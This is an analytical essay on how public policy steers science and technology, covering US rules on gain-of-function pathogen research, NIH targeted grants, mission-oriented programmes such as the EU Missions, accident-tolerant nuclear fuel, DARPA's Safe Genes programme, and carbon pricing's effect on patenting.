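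These few interviews show how a rule can have effects beyond its wording, but not how many scientists changed their plans. University officials have more to lose from permitting a forbidden experiment than from blocking a permitted one, because a violation puts the institution's funding at risk.

### Four reviews in seven years

The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and introduced a review system. NIH first chose projects on scientific merit, as usual. If its staff thought that a project might create or use an enhanced pathogen capable of causing a pandemic, they referred it to a committee in the health department, whose members were anonymous. The committee weighed the risks against the benefits and advised on whether NIH should fund the work. ASPR lists every project that it reviewed:

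| Referred | Project | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Airborne transmission of H7N9 bird flu | Funded with changes |
| 2018 | Transmission of bird flu in mammals | Funded with changes |
| 2019 | A network of influenza research centres | Risky part refused, the rest funded |
| 2024 | Not disclosed | Risky part refused; NIH funded none of the project |

The committee required changes to the two bird-flu projects as a condition of their grants, and it removed the riskiest work from the other two projects. No ethics paragraph in a European or British grant application is known to have had as much effect. But the system reviewed only four projects in about seven years, so its direct effect on the field can only have been small.

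It also delayed research. The two bird-flu projects had passed scientific review in 2013, but NIH did not release the money for the disputed experiments until 2019. An anonymous scientist told Undark about a February 2022 application to study mutations in a weakened form of the virus that causes Covid-19. After the team had spent hundreds of hours on paperwork, the application was refused in July 2024, partly because so much time had passed that the results might no longer be useful. Judging by the dates, this is almost certainly the undisclosed project in ASPR's list.

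The most bitter argument is about research that was never sent to the committee. The EcoHealth Alliance, an American non-profit, used an NIH grant to pay for experiments on bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. Critics say that the 2014 pause should have covered the experiments and that NIH should later have referred them for review. Defenders reply that the experiments did not make a virus better at infecting human cells, because the original virus could already infect them. NIH reportedly decided that the work did not meet the criteria for either the pause or the review.

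Nobody has established that these experiments, or any others, caused the Covid-19 pandemic. The dispute matters here because the agency funding the research also decided whether it needed an independent review. An agency that has judged a project worthwhile has some reason to read the criteria narrowly, even if everyone involved acts in good faith. The public could not check these decisions. The Congressional Research Service notes that the department never published how many projects, if any, researchers withdrew after a referral.

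In 2023 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, recommended standard terms for identifying projects that needed departmental review, so that staff would apply the criteria consistently. The health department had still not adopted them by December 2025, according to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026).

The new audit, completed in January 2026, was more favorable about the department's ordinary procedures. The department's agencies generally identified the risks of a pathogen and an experiment, checked the proposed precautions, and could refuse to fund work whose risks they could not reduce. But they did not always tell the public what they had found. GAO recommended publishing more, and the department neither agreed nor disagreed.

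GAO also found agreement in the literature that the research had taught scientists how pathogens spread and cause disease, but not on whether it had led to vaccines or treatments. Of eight experts the auditors interviewed, four thought it had helped and four did not. This disagreement makes review difficult, because committees must weigh benefits against risks without an agreed estimate of the benefits. GAO examined procedures through documents and interviews, but did not test whether reviewers had identified the right projects.

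### Suspension in 2025 and a ban in 2026

In May 2024 the Biden administration announced a broader review policy, due to start a year later. Before it could have much effect, President Donald Trump issued an executive order in May 2025 that required agencies to suspend "dangerous gain-of-function research" and write a replacement policy. Even some supporters of tighter rules were uneasy, and the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health summarised experts' concerns that the vague wording could stop low-risk studies with large benefits.

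NIH suspended 40 projects in July 2025. The libertarian magazine Reason (2025) reported that critics of gain-of-function research also faulted the list, because it included work on bacteria and fungi that posed minimal risk to the public. NIH had asked about many more kinds of organism than in 2014 and produced a longer list, which satisfied few people.

On 20 July 2026 the United States Government (2026) published its *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, which replaces case-by-case approval with a ban on federal funding for the most dangerous category of research. To fall in this category, research must aim at, achieve or carry a substantial risk of at least one of seven outcomes, such as making a biological agent more transmissible, more harmful or resistant to treatment. It must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". The policy covers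 pathogens of people, animals and plants, and has no fixed list of organisms.

A new independent body reviews research that might fall within the definition and recommends whether an agency can fund it. It should normally answer within 90 days. The two bird-flu projects got permission in 2019 by promising better precautions, but researchers cannot get banned work approved that way. They have to change the experiment so that it no longer meets the definition.

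An institution that breaks the rules can lose its current federal funding and become ineligible for new life-science money for up to five years. Grant agreements must also state that compliance affects the government's decision to pay. This wording helps support lawsuits under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money obtained by deception. Whistleblowers can bring these cases and keep part of the money.

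The known effects so far are mostly delays. NIH told scientists in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that suspended projects would stay suspended until the agency had its own rules for carrying out the policy. The review body was due in October and the rules in mid-November. ASPR's record lists no reviews under the new policy, and ASPR says it will give details of the review body later.

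About half of the 40 suspended projects concern tuberculosis, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. Scientists quoted in the article object that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable. So many of these projects may be on the list because the criteria are broad and tuberculosis researchers often study drug resistance. The list also includes some research on antibodies.

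Scientists disagree about the rules' likely effects. The American Society for Microbiology said the ban would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP News' *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, says in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* that officials could apply the policy in ways that range "from too permissive to too restrictive". His point is hard to dispute, because the decisive phrase about societal consequences is open to interpretation and nobody has yet seen how the review body will interpret it.

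In October, NIH revived a network for studying emerging diseases but barred it from searching for new viruses in wildlife. Researchers said this contradicted the network's purpose, according to SEJ's *NIH Revives Network To Study Emerging Diseases, But With New Restrictions* (2026). Collecting viruses is not one of the seven outcomes in the July definition, so the restriction may be a separate decision. Even so, the funder clearly changed the direction of research, because the network can continue only by studying something else.

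### Who decides that a project needs review

The number of projects that a rule catches depends on its definition and on who has to apply it. Both have changed several times:

| Rule | Who identified the projects | Projects identified |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 pause | NIH staff | 18, of which NIH exempted at least 7 |
| 2017 review | NIH staff, after choosing the project on merit | 4 in about seven years |
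| 2025 suspension | NIH, under a presidential order | 40 |
| 2026 ban | The researcher, then the institution and the funding agency | None published |

The agency found 40 projects to suspend when the president wanted the research stopped, and four to refer when it was free to interpret the criteria itself. The definitions differ too much for these figures to isolate the effect of who made the decision.

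Under the 2026 policy, a researcher must state in writing, before applying for money, whether her project is, or might be, dangerous gain-of-function research. An official at her institution certifies the application, and the funding agency checks her answer. If she answers yes, she and a committee at her institution must analyse the risks and benefits, and she must wait for the review body. If she answers no, the review body may select her answer for a random audit, but it can audit no more than a quarter of such answers each year.

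At least three out of four negative answers will therefore not be randomly audited, and the share is probably higher. NIH alone typically makes around 10,000 new research grants a year, so auditing a quarter of them would mean about 2,500 checks. A researcher who is confident that her project is safe has good reason to answer no and avoid the delay.

The penalties create the opposite incentive. A researcher can lose her funding for failing, even unintentionally, to recognise that her work has become dangerous. If her project is borderline, she might flag it to be safe, or drop it and choose an easier subject. The policy could therefore change the direction of research a good deal while the review body appears to have little to do. If the interviews in Undark are any guide, this is the more likely outcome in fields such as influenza.

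An independent body removes one weakness of the 2017 system, because the agency that wants to fund a project no longer has the main say over its risks. Agencies must also send the body every answer, positive or negative, for projects they are considering, which would let it look for cases like the Wuhan experiments. Its independence will depend on how its members are chosen. A critic quoted by Infection Control Today (2026) asked who would choose them, and the policy says only that the federal funding agencies will set up the body.

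### Research on private money

The consulting firm Gryphon Scientific estimated in a 2023 study, cited by the Congressional Research Service, that the private sector carries out about a quarter of American research on human pathogens. Anyone who holds one of the most dangerous listed pathogens must register with the government, whoever funds the work, because Congress put that duty into law. But the 2017 review applied only to federally funded research, and so does the funding ban.

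The 2026 policy extends funding conditions about as far as they can go. An institution that receives federal life-science funding must check all its research against the definitions and report dangerous work that other funders pay for. The policy does not explicitly forbid such work, but a university with hundreds of millions of dollars in grants is unlikely to risk losing them. This would make it harder to do what Harvard did in response to the stem-cell limits, when it raised private money and continued the research in a separate laboratory.

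A company with no federal funding faces much weaker pressure. The government "strongly encourages" it to adopt similar procedures and warns that failing to do so may affect its chances of getting public money later, which matters little to a company that never intends to apply. The ban also excludes purely computational research, including the use of software to design new biological agents, unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person on the government's list of concerns.

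Research could also move abroad, as the anonymous scientist in Undark warned. Nobody has yet measured this for pathogen research as Furman and colleagues did for stem cells, and it would be harder to measure because only about a dozen laboratories worldwide do the riskiest work, too few for reliable statistics. The federal government has assigned a working group to examine privately funded research, and it acknowledges in the policy that stopping all such work by American organisations would require new legislation.

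## Public money aimed at a chosen goal

A ban leaves scientists free to work on anything it doesn't cover. A government that wants something in particular, such as a vaccine for a new virus or a nuclear fuel that withstands accidents better, can set aside money for it and invite people to apply. This needs little policing, because scientists who dislike the goal don't have to apply. But scientists have specialised skills and equipment, so it may take a lot of money to attract anyone who isn't already working on the subject.

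### The price of a small change of topic

Most NIH applicants propose their own topics, but NIH also publishes targeted calls, which reserve money for topics it has chosen. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) uses these calls to estimate how much money it takes to move a scientist to a different topic. The data cover about 140,000 scientists who could have applied. Pairing each scientist with each call gives 20 million possible applications, of which scientists submitted about one in 1,800.

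Myers also needed to know how far each call was from a scientist's earlier work. The measure comes from software that finds related articles in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. Leaving out the statistical details, the similarity of two documents is a sum over all the topics they share:

similarity = sum of (weight of the topic in the first document × its weight in the second ÷ how common the topic is)

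When two papers both mention cells, this adds little to their score, because nearly every biology paper mentions cells. A shared topic that is a hundred times rarer, with the same weight, adds a hundred times as much.

A call's similarity to a scientist's recent papers affected the chance of an application far more than its budget did. In one version of the analysis, a call that was one standard deviation more similar raised that chance by 0.175 percentage points, while a budget one standard deviation larger raised it by 0.041 points. (A standard deviation measures how much something typically varies.) The effect of similarity was concentrated among the closest matches. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1 per cent for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

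These figures account for competition. A call with a large budget attracts more applicants, which makes it less attractive to each of them, so a simple comparison would understate how much scientists care about money. Myers corrected for this by estimating how many rivals each scientist would expect. Without the correction, the estimated effect of a larger budget is only a little over half as big.

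Myers illustrates the cost of changing research topics with the example of a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. The table shows possible next projects for her, based on how far NIH applicants typically move from their earlier work.

| Distance from her last project | Possible next project |
|---|---|
| Closer than average, by one standard deviation | A dengue vaccine, tested in rhesus monkeys |
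| Average | A vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV, tested in rhesus monkeys |
| Further than average, by one standard deviation | A new method for monitoring genetic changes in viruses |

Myers estimates that she would want four times as much expected funding to move from the first row to the second, even though she would still be testing vaccines against viruses in the same animal. Suppose the dengue project gives her a one-in-five chance of winning $400,000 a year, about the average first-year award in the data. Her expected funding is $80,000 a year. The second project would have to offer $320,000 in expected funding, which at the same odds means a grant of $1.6 million a year.

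A 2018 draft of the paper put the extra cost at $1 million a year, according to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). The estimate covers everything that discourages scientists from changing subjects. A single piece of laboratory equipment can cost more than $100,000, and a scientist who switches also has to learn a new literature and may like the new subject less.

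The true cost of moving could be somewhat lower. NIH staff told Myers that they use targeted calls to fill gaps in what the agency funds, so the calls may favour subjects that scientists already had reasons to avoid. In that case, part of the apparent cost comes from the unpopularity of those subjects. Pressure from Congress could have the opposite effect, because Congress tends to ask about diseases where there is both a need and a scientific opportunity. But NIH often dilutes such requests. When Congress asked for Zika research after the outbreak, NIH included a Zika vaccine in a broad call that also covered many other viruses and bacteria.

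Winners of targeted NIH grants received 8 to 22 per cent more in their first year than comparable winners of ordinary grants, far less than a fourfold premium. A premium that small will mostly attract people who already work near the subject. This may still be useful because the money lets them do more, but it steers research less than the title of the call suggests.

The grants do not seem to have produced worse science. With all of Myers's controls, winning either kind of grant raised by about 7 per cent the average standing of the journals in which a scientist published. Myers concludes that the extra cost of targeted research may be more than offset because more productive scientists pursue targeted grants. In the draft, Myers had concluded more cautiously that targeted and untargeted research had similar costs and benefits.

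It is less clear whether scientists stay with the new topic. *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?* (Dinerstein, 2019), a summary of the draft for general readers, reports that many returned to their main interests when the grant ended. It adds that, according to the draft, lasting change would probably need "much larger, sustained" investment. This is plausible, since the skills and equipment that made it hard to leave the old topic would also make it easy to go back. But the summary is weak evidence because it is a second-hand account of an early version.

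Paying people who have not yet chosen a specialism may be cheaper. A doctoral student has no laboratory to re-equip and no ten-year record in another subject. Myers did not study students, but if redirecting scientists is expensive because of what they have already invested, funding new fellowships should redirect more people per dollar than funding established researchers.

### Mazzucato's case for missions

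NIH's targeted calls offer scientists money but change nothing else. The economist Mariana Mazzucato of University College London argues that governments should be much more ambitious and use many of their powers at once. She makes the best-known case for missions in *The Entrepreneurial State* (2013) and *Mission Economy* (2021), and she advised the European Commission on its missions.

She starts from the idea that innovation always has a direction, and that governments have often chosen it. American public money paid for early work on the internet, satellite navigation, touch screens and voice assistants, which Apple later combined in the iPhone. Private investors came in after the state had taken the greatest risk. If governments stop choosing, research follows the interests of whoever pays for it, and few companies will fund work that might take 20 years to earn a return or that mainly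 benefits people who are not their customers.

She then argues that a clear goal can do more than a subsidy. A company that could make cleaner steel may hesitate because there is no hydrogen supply, suitable regulation or buyer, while the hydrogen producer is waiting for the steelmaker. A believable public commitment lets all of them invest at the same time. In the Apollo programme, for example, President Kennedy set a goal and a deadline in 1961, and NASA left it to hundreds of thousands of people, many in private companies, to solve the problems that came up. NASA bought so many early integrated circuits that manufacturers learned to make them cheaply.

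Mazzucato expects some projects to fail, and thinks people should judge a government by its whole portfolio, as they would a venture capitalist. She also rejects conventional cost-benefit analysis as the main test. It works for choosing between two bridges, where the alternatives are known, but a mission is meant to create industries that do not yet exist. By this reasoning, nobody in 1961 could have sensibly estimated the value of cheap integrated circuits.

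This is a strong argument against leaving the direction of research to the market. It is a weaker argument for missions, because many of the examples show that public funding mattered but not that a goal and a deadline did. Azoulay and Li, in *Scientific Grant Funding*, describe how the drug company Novartis developed Gleevec, a highly effective leukaemia treatment, by building on studies of the disease's causes that NIH had funded between the 1960s and the 1980s. The public money was essential, but it paid for research into how the disease works, with no deadline for a drug.

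Economists have also disagreed about what missions do for growth. Matteo Deleidi and Mazzucato estimated that American military research, which they treat as mission spending, raised output more than ordinary government spending did. Shawn Kantor and Alexander Whalley studied the space race by comparing places and industries that were more and less suited to space technology. They found that NASA's contracts made related industries grow, but about as much as other government spending would have. Their comparison comes closer to showing what would have happened without the mission, so it deserves more weight on this point. Neither study tested whether a mission is a good way to reach its own goal, which matters more than growth when the goal is a safer technology.

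### Forty-nine missions

In *The State of the Entrepreneurial State*, Batbaatar, Larsson and colleagues (2024) looked for every study with evidence about actual missions. Most of the papers they found were purely theoretical. Only 28 described real cases. These papers covered 49 cases in total, ranging from wartime programmes to a Danish effort to give children more influence in their nurseries.

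| Outcome, according to the studies | Share of the 49 missions |
|---|---|
| Still under way | 59% |
| Success | 33% |
| Failure | 8% |

Of the roughly 20 missions that had ended, about 16 were classed as successes. Batbaatar and colleagues do not believe this success rate, which would be extraordinarily high for projects that are supposed to be risky. They classed a mission as a success if the original study described it as one, and none of those studies included a cost-benefit analysis or an estimate of what the money could have achieved elsewhere.

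The selection of cases is an even bigger problem. Successful programmes leave archives and attract historians, while agencies have good reason to let people forget their failures. Scholars also apply the label "mission" afterwards. They count the "green revolution", which greatly raised harvests in Mexico and southern Asia, as a mission although nobody set it up as one. A similar programme that achieved nothing would probably not be in the sample.

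A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Suppose governments complete 100 missions, of which 40 succeed and 60 fail, and researchers write about 20 of the successes but only 5 of the failures. A review of their work would find a success rate of 80 per cent, the same as in the real review, although the true rate is 40 per cent. Nobody knows the true rate for real missions.

Batbaatar and colleagues found that technological and agricultural missions succeeded more often than missions with broad social or ecological aims. They draw on the economist Richard Nelson, who asked in the 1970s why a country that could put a man on the moon could not teach poor children in its cities to read. His answer was that engineers could see how to reach the moon, but nobody knew a reliable way to fix the schools. Extra money and political will help most when people know roughly what to do.

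Nelson's explanation makes sense, but timing and measurement may also account for part of the pattern. Many of the technological missions date from the 1940s, 1950s and 1960s and ended long ago. The environmental ones tend to be recent, and some have deadlines as late as 2050, so they have not had time to succeed. People can also agree more easily that a rocket has landed than that a society has become more inclusive. A technical goal does not guarantee success, either. The United States tried and failed to develop high-speed passenger trains, the Metroliners, in the same years and the same region as Apollo.

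The review also describes how missions go wrong. Only about half of the 49 missions had a deadline, and at least four of those continued past it. Most did not meet the OECD's own definition of a mission, which requires a measurable, ambitious and time-bound target. An Australian-funded project to protect forests in Indonesia aimed to reduce deforestation and carbon emissions, but gradually shrank to little more than a demonstration. Established companies can also pull a mission back towards what they already do, often unintentionally, because the officials running it depend on them for advice and participation.

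Batbaatar and colleagues criticize the approach, and their chapter appears in a book subtitled "Questioning the Mission Economy". Their evidence shows only that nobody has established how often missions succeed, not that missions fail. Mazzucato's objection to cost-benefit analysis partly addresses their criticism, since the benefits of a new industry are hard to predict, but it applies to decisions made in advance. Once a mission has ended, its costs are known and many of its benefits are visible, yet none of the 49 had been assessed with a cost-benefit analysis.

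### Climate missions and the EU Missions

Most recent missions address climate change, which combines technical problems with the social kind that worried Nelson. The OECD studied 101 missions meant to help reach net-zero greenhouse gas emissions. It found that ministries and agencies coordinated better and that their plans fitted together better. But research and innovation agencies still ran most of the missions. They could fund a new heat pump but could not change building rules, rebuild the electricity grid or make private investors join in.

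This is a serious weakness because Mazzucato's argument depends on the government using all its powers together. A mission run by a research agency alone is more like a large, targeted call for research proposals. In its later report, the OECD still thought it was too early to judge missions.

The European Union's programme is the most prominent test. In 2021 the Commission started five missions within Horizon Europe, most of them with targets for 2030:

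- make 100 cities climate-neutral;
- help at least 150 regions and communities prepare for climate change;
- improve the lives of more than three million people through better prevention and treatment of cancer;
- restore the health of oceans and rivers;
- set up 100 "living labs" and model sites for healthy soil.

The targets vary a good deal in quality. Living labs are easy to count, but a hundred of them could open without improving much soil. The cancer target concerns an important outcome, but treatments were improving before the mission began, so it is hard to identify three million people whose lives are better because of the mission.

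The mission on cities has the clearest goal. In 2022 the Commission chose 112 cities, including 12 outside the EU, from 377 applicants. Each city then writes a "climate city contract" with its commitments and an investment plan, and the Commission awards a label if it approves. By May 2025, 92 of the cities had the label. This is quick progress for a public programme, but a city can get the label before it has carried out any of its plan.

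In its July 2023 assessment, the Commission decided to continue all five missions. It pointed to the many cities and regions that had signed up, and acknowledged that the missions needed stronger political support and more money from outside the research budget. Two years was too short to judge results, and the Commission could not be entirely independent in assessing missions it had designed. Even so, its diagnosis matches the OECD's. The research programme can help a city test electric buses, for example, but the city needs far more money from other sources to buy a whole fleet.

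Researchers could evaluate the mission better with a difference-in-differences study comparing emissions in the chosen cities with those in the about 265 cities that applied and were not chosen. The Commission probably favoured cities that were better prepared, which would make the mission look more effective than it was. Comparing cities that were narrowly accepted with those that were narrowly rejected would reduce this bias. Without such a comparison, it will be hard in 2030 to separate the mission's effect from that of European carbon prices and national laws, which apply to cities with and without a label.

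### Evidence from firms that only just won

The US Department of Energy ranks small firms that apply for grants to develop new energy technology. Sabrina Howell, an economist at New York University, compared firms just above the cut-off for funding with firms just below it, which should have been about equally promising. An early-stage grant of about $150,000 roughly doubled a firm's chance of later receiving venture capital, from about 10 to 19 per cent. Larger grants at a later stage had little effect on that chance.

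These results suggest that a fairly small public grant can determine whether a technology is developed further, particularly when it pays for a first prototype that investors can look at. They are much better evidence than a list of successful products, because the firms that narrowly missed out show what would have happened without the grant. But Howell measured whether companies succeeded, not whether their products were cleaner or safer than those they replaced. No comparable study exists for the programmes that paid specifically for safety, so their effect has to be judged from what they built and what others were building at the time.

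### A nuclear fuel that survives longer

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the reactors' cooling systems at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan. Most reactors hold their uranium fuel in thin tubes of zirconium alloy, called cladding. Zirconium works very well in normal operation, but when it gets hot enough it reacts with steam, which releases more heat and produces hydrogen. At Fukushima, hydrogen explosions wrecked three reactor buildings.

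Congress responded by telling the Department of Energy to develop fuel that would better tolerate such accidents. It set a target to put the first test fuel into a commercial reactor by 2022. The department worked with national laboratories, power station owners and the three companies that supply most American reactor fuel: Westinghouse, Framatome and General Electric's fuel business. The three companies received about $111 million in one round of awards announced in 2019. Congress has provided tens of millions of dollars for the work in most years.

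The programme met its deadline four years early, in 2018, when General Electric's fuel business placed test rods in the Hatch power station in Georgia. Framatome placed rods at Vogtle, also in Georgia, in 2019, and Westinghouse did the same at Byron in Illinois later that year. In 2021 the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland loaded the first complete assembly of Framatome's new fuel.

The companies worked on designs that differed greatly in ambition:

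| Design | How it differs from ordinary fuel | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Coated cladding | A thin layer of chromium on the usual zirconium tube | Test assemblies in several commercial reactors |
| Iron-based cladding | A different metal, which reacts much more slowly with steam | Test rods in a commercial reactor |
| Silicon carbide cladding | A ceramic that withstands far higher temperatures | Still in development, mainly because it is brittle and hard to seal |

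The coating is the furthest along in development because it requires the least change. Manufacturers can keep most of their equipment, and regulators can rely on decades of data about zirconium. But it is also the least protective option, because at about 1,330°C the chromium and zirconium begin to melt together and the coating stops working. It would give operators some extra time to restore cooling, but the fuel would still melt if cooling were lost for days, as at Fukushima. As with Myers's virologist, a funder with a limited budget gets something close to what people were already making.

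By 2026 no American reactor was running on a full core of coated fuel. This slow pace is not surprising, because fuel spends several years in a reactor, engineers then have to examine it, and the regulator needs the results before it can approve wider use. Operators also replace only part of the fuel at a time, so a complete change takes years even after approval.

The companies have found a commercial reason to continue. They are combining the new cladding with more highly enriched uranium, which would let plants run longer between refuelling stops and get more energy from each assembly. In 2025 the Vogtle plant loaded test assemblies containing uranium enriched beyond the usual limit of 5 per cent. Plant owners may well pay for fewer shutdowns even if they would not pay extra for a slightly safer core. That makes the fuel more likely to be used, but critics worry that operators will give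 up some of the added safety margin by running the fuel harder.

Some of the companies would probably have developed coated fuel without the American programme. Framatome is French, and French researchers were working on chromium coatings with their own government's support. Russia, Japan, South Korea and China also started programmes. But nearly all of these depended on public money, and before Fukushima the industry had spent decades improving zirconium for everyday performance while no customer asked for anything more accident-resistant. The American programme also provided test reactors that no fuel company could have built for itself. It very likely brought the tests in American power stations forward by several years, but there is less reason to think that coated fuel would never have existed without it.

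The government also responded to Fukushima with a 2012 order from the nuclear regulator that every American plant prepare for a long loss of power. Within about five years, almost all of them had extra portable pumps and generators. Comparing this with the fuel programme is hardly fair, because the pumps were existing technology and much simpler than a new fuel. But for quickly reducing the risk of another Fukushima, the order is a more useful example than the grants.

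### An off switch for gene editing

The Department of Energy wanted a better version of a product already on sale, while DARPA, the US military's agency for high-risk research, funded safety work in a field with hardly any products. By 2016 biologists could change the DNA of living things cheaply with CRISPR, a tool that uses a protein to cut DNA at a chosen place. They could also build gene drives, in which an edited gene passes to almost all of an animal's offspring instead of the usual half. A gene drive could stop wild mosquitoes from carrying malaria, but it might also spread across borders, and nobody knew how to reverse it.

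In 2017 DARPA announced its Safe Genes programme, with $65 million over four years for seven teams. Their leaders were at the Broad Institute, Harvard Medical School, Massachusetts General Hospital, MIT, North Carolina State University and the University of California's campuses at Berkeley and Riverside. DARPA asked the teams for ways to control when and where gene editing happens, block unwanted editing, and remove engineered genes from a population.

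Each team received an average of about $2.3 million a year, more than the extra $1 million a year in Myers's draft, though each had to split the money among several laboratories. DARPA also chose people who already led the field, so they didn't have to change topic much. Jennifer Doudna, who ran the Berkeley team, had co-invented CRISPR editing, and Kevin Esvelt at MIT had been among the first to propose CRISPR gene drives and to warn about them.

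The teams produced several working tools and some promising designs:

- Amit Choudhary's team at the Broad Institute found small molecules that switch off the cutting protein, which a doctor could in principle give as a drug.
- Doudna's team studied proteins that viruses use to disable CRISPR in bacteria, and adapted them as a brake on editing.
- Omar Akbari's team built a "split" gene drive in the mosquito that spreads dengue. Its two halves sit in different places in the DNA, and only one of them is inherited at the higher rate, so the drive should fade away.
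- Esvelt's team worked on "daisy" drives, a chain of elements in which each one drives the next. The first element is not driven, so natural inheritance gradually removes it, then the second, and eventually the drive stops.

The first two can stop editing inside a cell. The other two limit how far a gene drive can spread, which is easier than removing one that has escaped. DARPA's third aim, restoring a wild population to its original state, remained the furthest from practical use.

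The programme may also have increased some of the risks it was meant to control. Scientists need gene drives to test ways of stopping them, and DARPA became one of the largest funders of the technology. The North Carolina team, for example, worked on drives that could wipe out invasive mice on islands. In late 2017 campaigners published emails about the agency's role and argued that a military funder should not be leading the field. DARPA defended its funding by saying that others would develop gene drives anyway and that the United States needed to know how to stop them. This is a reasonable argument for funding countermeasures, but a less convincing one for funding new gene drives to test them on.

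None of the tools was in regular use outside research by 2026. Nobody had released a gene-drive animal in the wild, so no one had needed to recall one. In medicine, the first approved CRISPR treatment edits a patient's blood cells outside the body, where doctors can check them before putting them back. Treatments that edit cells inside the body usually deliver temporary genetic instructions for making the cutting protein, and these break down within days without any extra drug.

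It is also unclear how much of this research DARPA caused. Before the awards, scientists had already discovered the viral proteins that block CRISPR (in 2013), and Esvelt and his colleagues had described daisy drives (in 2016). Both lines of work would probably have continued on other grants. DARPA is more likely to have caused, or at least sped up, the search for drug-like inhibitors, because that search takes a good deal of chemistry and would not obviously lead to a product. Nobody requires a company developing a gene-editing medicine to add such a drug to its treatment, and a company that did so would have to test the combination and justify it to regulators.

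## Laws and prices that change what firms develop

DARPA could pay scientists to invent an off switch for gene editing, but it could not make a drug company use one. A company can refuse a grant, but it can avoid a tax on its product or a ban on selling it only by leaving the market.

### When the safer design pays

Directed technical change is an economic theory about which technologies people choose to improve. *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) applied it to pollution. In the paper's model, scientists work on either clean or dirty technology, whichever offers the higher expected profit. A technology is more profitable to improve if its products sell at a higher price, if its market is larger, or if it is already more advanced, because new inventions build on old ones. Dirty technology starts with a large market and a long lead, so without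 intervention, scientists keep improving it and the lead grows.

The same reasoning applies to a firm that has to choose between a safer and a riskier design. It will develop the safer one if that gives it a higher expected profit. Expected profit is the income the firm expects from sales, minus its costs, with four adjustments that a government can influence:

- taxes, which the firm pays on a product or on the pollution it causes;
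- subsidies, which are public money for developing or selling a product;
- expected liability, which is the compensation the firm would owe to people its product harmed, multiplied by the chance of having to pay it;
- expected penalties, which are the fines for breaking a law, multiplied by the chance that the government imposes them.

Suppose a firm is choosing between two home batteries, one of which is more likely to catch fire. The firm sees a 10 per cent chance that the riskier battery will cost it $50 million in compensation, an expected liability of $5 million. The government then introduces a $60 million fine for selling a battery that fails a fire test, and the firm thinks it has a 50 per cent chance of having to pay it.

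| $ million | Riskier battery | Safer battery |
|---|---|---|
| Sales income minus production costs | 100 | 90 |
| Development cost | −20 | −30 |
| Expected liability | −5 | 0 |
| **Expected profit without the law** | **75** | **60** |
| Expected penalty | −30 | 0 |
| **Expected profit with the law** | **45** | **60** |

The fine makes the safer battery the better choice, and so would a tax of more than $15 million on the riskier battery or a subsidy of more than $15 million for the safer one. But if the firm sees only a 20 per cent chance of paying the fine, the expected penalty falls to $12 million and the riskier battery is again the better choice, at $63 million compared with $60 million for the safer one.

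Now suppose the government waits five years. By then the firm has refined the riskier battery, so the next version costs $10 million less to develop and earns $20 million more. Without the law, the firm would expect a $105 million profit from that version, but still only $60 million from the safer battery, which it has neglected. A 50 per cent chance of a $60 million fine is no longer enough to make the firm choose the safer battery. The fine would have to exceed $90 million, whereas at the start anything above $30 million would have worked.

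Acemoglu and his colleagues reach the same conclusion about delay for a whole economy. They also find that intervention can be temporary if the clean technology is a very good substitute for the dirty one, because once the clean technology is far enough ahead, scientists will keep improving it for profit. If it is a poorer substitute, the government has to keep intervening. They recommend combining a carbon tax with research subsidies, since a tax high enough to redirect research by itself would do unnecessary economic damage.

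### Fuel prices and car patents

In *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016) tested the theory on the car industry. They classed patents for electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles as clean and those for combustion engines as dirty. To leave out trivial inventions, they counted only those patented in Europe, Japan and the United States. The data cover 3,412 companies and individual inventors from 1986 to 2005.

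Aghion and colleagues used fuel prices as a proxy for a carbon tax, because taxes explain most of the differences between countries in how fuel prices changed. These changes affect some firms more than others. A company that took out 20 patents in the United States and 10 in Germany before 1986 probably expected to sell more cars in America, so the researchers gave American prices more weight for that company. This let them compare firms that faced different price changes in the same year.

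A 10 per cent higher fuel price went with about 10 per cent more clean patents and 6 per cent fewer dirty ones. A 10 per cent higher fuel tax went with 4 per cent more clean patents and 2 per cent fewer dirty ones. Electricity prices had the opposite effect, as the theory predicts, because expensive electricity makes electric cars less attractive. If growing concern about the climate had caused both the higher prices and the clean patents, higher electricity prices should also have gone with more clean patents.

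The evidence is therefore fairly convincing on the direction of the effect, but less so on its size. With another statistical method, the estimated increase in clean patents was only about 2 per cent and too imprecise to distinguish from zero, although that method relies on an assumption that probably does not hold for these data.

The study also measured how much a firm's existing patents affect what it develops next. A firm with a 10 per cent larger stock of dirty patents later produced 5.6 per cent more dirty patents but only 1.4 per cent more clean ones. In a simulation with fuel prices fixed at their 2005 level, the world's stock of clean car patents did not overtake the dirty stock until well after 2030. An immediate, permanent and worldwide fuel price rise of 40 per cent brought that date forward to 2020. Aghion and colleagues call this a rough exploration, not a forecast.

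### The European carbon market

Since 2005, the European Union has limited the total emissions of its power stations and large factories. Firms need a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit and can trade permits with each other, which puts a price on pollution. The rules apply to sites above a certain size, such as combustion plants of more than 20 megawatts, so a firm with one large boiler may need permits while a similar firm with two small boilers does not.

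Calel and Dechezleprêtre (2016), in *Environmental Policy and Directed Technological Change*, used these thresholds to compare firms inside the market with similar firms outside it. They found that the market increased covered firms' low-carbon patenting by as much as 10 per cent without reducing their patenting in other fields.

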